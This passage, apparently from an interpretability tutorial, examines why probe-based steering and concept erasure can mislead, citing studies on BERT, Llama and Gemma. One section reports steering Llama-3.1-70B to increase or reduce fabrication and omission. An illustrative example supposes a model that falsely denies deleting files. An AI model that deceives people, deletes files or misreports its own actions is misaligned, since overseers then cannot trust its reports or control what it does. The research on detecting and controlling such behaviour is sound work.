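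In that experiment, the researchers could show the caption on its own by shuffling all the other pixels. The TCAV score can mislead when one direction mixes a concept with its confound. Suppose a layer has one activation for cars and one for roads, and the network's "taxi" score is twice the road activation. The gradient of the taxi score is then (0, 2). If the fitted "car" direction is (0.6, 0.8), the sensitivity is 0 × 0.6 + 2 × 0.8 = 1.6 for every image. Because the sensitivity is always positive, the TCAV score is 1. A researcher would conclude that the network uses cars to recognise taxis, when it uses only roads.

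Steering has the same problem. Adding five times this direction raises the car activation by 3 and the road activation by 4. The taxi score rises by 8, entirely because of the increase in road activation.

### Steering one concept and moving others

Mueller and colleagues measured such side effects on their generated sentences, which they had labeled for voice, tense, sentiment and subject matter. They steered features from sparse autoencoders rather than probe directions. For each value of a concept, such as "past tense", they chose the feature that tracked it best and set it to five times its highest normal activation. They then used probes at the model's final layer to measure how much every concept had shifted.

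Steering usually strengthened the intended concept, but it often changed others as well. On average, the intended change was 0.25 to 0.84 times as large as the changes in the other concepts combined, depending on the model, the type of autoencoder and the training data. Each total covers seven to nine other concepts, so a typical side effect was roughly 15% to 50% as large as the intended effect.

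The earlier correlational tests didn't reveal this, because most features predicted only one concept. Interactions between features don't explain it, since steering two features at once had almost exactly the sum of their separate effects. Strong steering may have made the side effects worse, because activations at five times their usual maximum are unlike anything the model normally processes. Still, steering a feature that predicts only one concept can evidently change several.

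### Steering towards and away from deception

Luikham tested whether directions for instructed and spontaneous deception also control deception. The directions were differences of means, computed separately for fabrication (stating something false) and omission (leaving out a relevant fact). Luikham added or subtracted them at layers 19 to 32 of Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct while the model wrote each new reply. Another language model rated the replies for deception from 0 to 100. The table gives the average ratings on the spontaneous prompts, which contained no instruction to deceive.

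| Type of deception | No steering | Instructed direction subtracted | Instructed direction added | Spontaneous direction subtracted | Spontaneous direction added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fabrication | 6.2 | 1.3 | 84.8 | 3.6 | 45.9 |
| Omission | 49.7 | 17.4 | 75.5 | 14.0 | 87.8 |

The model rarely fabricated on these prompts without steering, so Luikham looked separately at the replies in which it did. Subtracting the instructed direction made 96.55% of them honest, and subtracting the spontaneous one made 86.2% honest. Subtracting random directions made 35% honest, averaged over six directions. Without that comparison, a 35% reduction in fabrication might have looked like success. The number of replies was small, but the instructed and spontaneous directions both had a much larger effect than the random ones.

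Probes detected deception best on the tokens of the reply, but directions computed from the last token of the prompt steered the model best, even though probes had found little sign of spontaneous deception there. The instructed directions also generally steered better than the spontaneous ones, although the spontaneous probes had transferred better. On prompts that told the model to fabricate, subtracting the instructed direction cut the average rating from 92.8 to 6.9, while subtracting the spontaneous one cut it only to 37.8.

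One possible reason is that the last prompt token comes before the model starts its reply. A direction from that point may represent something that leads to deception, while the model produces the reply tokens as it deceives. In the instructed data, the direction could represent the instruction to deceive. Adding it would then be much like giving the model that instruction, and the model's compliance wouldn't show that the direction represents deception. This can't explain the spontaneous direction, which came from prompts without such an instruction. But the ratings covered only fabrication, omission and coherence, so they don't measure whether steering also changed other behavior, such as how obediently the model followed its other instructions.

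### How erasing gender can make a fair classifier unfair

A classifier's accuracy can fall after a concept is erased even if the classifier didn't need that concept. Kumar and colleagues show why, using a classifier that predicts people's professions.

Suppose each person has two activations, one for profession and one for gender, and the classifier uses only the sign of the first. The classifier is fair in the sense that gender doesn't influence its answers. A researcher who doesn't know this fits a gender probe to erase gender. The ideal direction is (0, 1), but by their lemma the fitted direction can tilt towards profession, for example to (0.6, 0.8). The table shows two people with the same profession and different genders.

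| Person | Original activations | After erasing (0, 1) | After erasing (0.6, 0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 2) | (1, 0) | (−0.32, 0.24) |
| B | (1, −2) | (1, 0) | (1.6, −1.2) |

For person A, v·z is 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 2 = 2.2, so erasing subtracts 2.2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.32, 1.76). The first activation changes sign and the classifier now gets A's profession wrong, while its answer for B stays the same. In general, if p is the original profession activation and g the gender activation, the new first activation is

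0.64p − 0.48g

The classifier's answers now depend on gender, which they didn't before. Its accuracy also falls, so the researcher would wrongly conclude that it had been using gender all along.

A common erasure method fits a probe, erases its direction, and repeats both steps on whatever remains. Kumar and colleagues prove that later rounds can't undo the damage from the first, and that enough rounds can destroy all the information in the activations. They confirmed the problem on classifiers they had trained not to use the erased concept. One classifier judged whether a sentence contained a number word, and the concept to erase was the sentence's length. The classifier's accuracy eventually fell to 50%, the same as guessing.

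Stopping early didn't solve the problem. In one version, the labels for length and number words agreed in 80% of the examples. By the time accuracy began to drop, changing a sentence's length shifted the classifier's predicted probability by about 25 percentage points, more than before the erasure. Kumar and colleagues therefore propose testing any erasure method on a classifier known not to use the concept, to see whether the classifier starts to use it.

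### Switching a concept instead of erasing it

A researcher can also switch a concept to its opposite value, for example from singular to plural. Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, compared switching with erasing in BERT. The model had to fill in the verb in sentences such as "the boy with the keys … the door", where "boy" determines whether the verb is singular and "keys" is a distraction. The researchers intervened on the number of the subject and used separate probes to measure two things:

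- Completeness is how fully the intervention changed the subject's number as intended.
- Selectivity is how little it changed the number of the other noun. (Hewitt and Liang used the same word for a different measure.)

They trained these checking probes on data in which the two nouns' numbers were independent, so that a probe for one noun's number would not partly detect the other's. Both measures run from 0 to 1. The table shows final-layer results for each method at its best setting.

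| Method | Type | Completeness | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlterRep | Switches, linear | 1.00 | 0.72 |
| FGSM | Switches, nonlinear | 0.89 | 0.40 |
| INLP | Erases, linear | 0.33 | 0.78 |
| RLACE | Erases, linear | 0.30 | 0.78 |

AlterRep and INLP use the same classifiers, so the difference in completeness comes from what each does with them. Canby and colleagues argue that Kumar and colleagues' criticism applies mainly to erasure. However, no English sentence has a subject that is neither singular nor plural, so erasing produces activations unlike any the checking probes were trained on. Some of erasure's low completeness may therefore be probe error. Even AlterRep, the most reliable method at this layer, noticeably disturbed the other noun. In layers 1 to 9, nonlinear methods were more reliable than AlterRep.

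### Why a failed intervention proves little

If erasing a concept doesn't change the model's behaviour, the model may not use the concept, the erasure may have left enough of it for the model to keep using, or later layers may rebuild it. Steering can fail because the push was too weak, was applied at the wrong layer, or followed a direction that only correlates with the one the model uses.

The truth directions of Ying and colleagues illustrate the difficulty. They took one general direction and 14 that each worked for a single kind of truth, and moved the activations of Llama-3.1-8B along each one. For 1,024 factual questions, they compared the model's probability for the correct answer with its probability for a wrong answer of the same type, such as another person's name. Their measure was the change in

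log P(correct) − log P(wrong)

The specific directions raised this by 0.05 on average, which means the ratio of the two probabilities rose by about 5%. The general direction lowered it by 0.07, so the ratio fell by about 7%. The general direction made both answers more likely, especially the wrong one.

Ying and colleagues suggest that the general direction combines several specific ones, and that only the specific ones influence answers. Sycophancy may have contributed, since the direction specific to sycophantic lies did even more harm than the general direction and had little to do with these questions. But the researchers tested only one general direction and did not report a comparison with random ones. Changing the model along almost any direction might produce effects this small, so they are weak evidence that the model uses the specific directions or ignores the general one.

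Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) report a larger failure in *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*. They asked Gemma 2-2B-it about real places and things, and about invented ones, such as the capital of "Norlandia". From layer 5 onwards, a probe separated real from invented with an AUROC of 1.000, yet the model usually made up an answer when asked about something invented. Adding the difference-of-means direction for "invented" should have made the model refuse more often, but it refused less often.

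Galeone and colleagues conclude that detecting an invented name and acting on it are separate processes. But the probe may instead have detected unfamiliar names. The size of a name's input embedding, before any layer had processed it, identified the invented names with 83% accuracy. The researchers point out that the model's activations also distinguish obscure real things from well-known ones, but obrscure names are rarer too. If the probe only measured how unusual a name looked, that would help explain why pushing along its direction didn't produce refusals.

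The researchers got better results with a direction built from the model's output weights for cautious openings such as "Unfortunately", then turned 15° towards a refusal direction. When questions involved subtle inventions, such as a treaty that never existed, refusals rose from 13% to 60%. The model wrongly refused only one of 55 questions about real things. It is unclear how much the turn contributed. In a smaller test, the model refused 85% of questions about invented names with the unturned direction and 90% with the turned one, a difference of one question in 20.

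### A direction that both detects and controls

One steering experiment in the same study clearly succeeded. When asked for JSON, a data format that begins with a brace, Gemma always wrapped its output in the marks that set off a block of code. Galeone and colleagues subtracted the output weights for those marks from the output weights for the opening brace. The resulting direction distinguished wrapped from unwrapped output, and adding it at layers 20 to 25 removed the wrapping on every query. The JSON was still valid and the arithmetic answers in it were still correct, so the steering hadn't simply disrupted the model.

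The controls were good. None of 100 random directions of the same length affected the wrapping, nor did ten directions built from unrelated word pairs. The second control is stricter because those directions also change the output in a meaningful way.

But this direction came from the weights for the symbols the researchers wanted to encourage or suppress, not from examples, so using it is close to editing the output directly. A direction fitted to examples of wrapped and clean output was nearly perpendicular to it. The experiment shows that one direction can both detect and control a behaviour, but not that fitting a probe to examples would find that direction.

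### What a more informative test would measure

A researcher testing a lie direction should measure its effect on lying and on every confound listed in advance. Random directions of the same length show how much any push of that size changes each measure. A lie direction can easily have a larger effect than random ones, so the test should also include a direction fitted to a suspected confound. Suppose a model falsely denies deleting files, and subtracting each direction changes its behaviour by the following amounts, in percentage points.

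| Measure | Lie direction | Role-play direction | Range of 100 random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| False denials | −60 | −5 | −8 to 7 |
| Replies that stay in character | −2 | −55 | −6 to 6 |
| Replies that follow formatting instructions | 1 | −3 | −5 to 5 |
| Correct answers to ordinary questions | −1 | −2 | −4 to 3 |

These imaginary results would be good evidence that the model uses something specific to lying. Changing the lie direction affects false denials far more than changing any random direction does, and its other effects are within the range seen for random directions. The results for the role-play direction show that the test can detect a change in role-play. If changing the lie direction had also reduced staying in character by 50 points, the fall in denials might have come from the loss of role-play.

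The researcher should use prompts outside the test set to choose the layer and how strongly to push along the direction, since trying many combinations on the test prompts would make a chance effect look real. If erasing the direction doesn't change the model's behavior, the researcher should check with an independently trained probe that the information is gone before concluding that the model doesn't use it.
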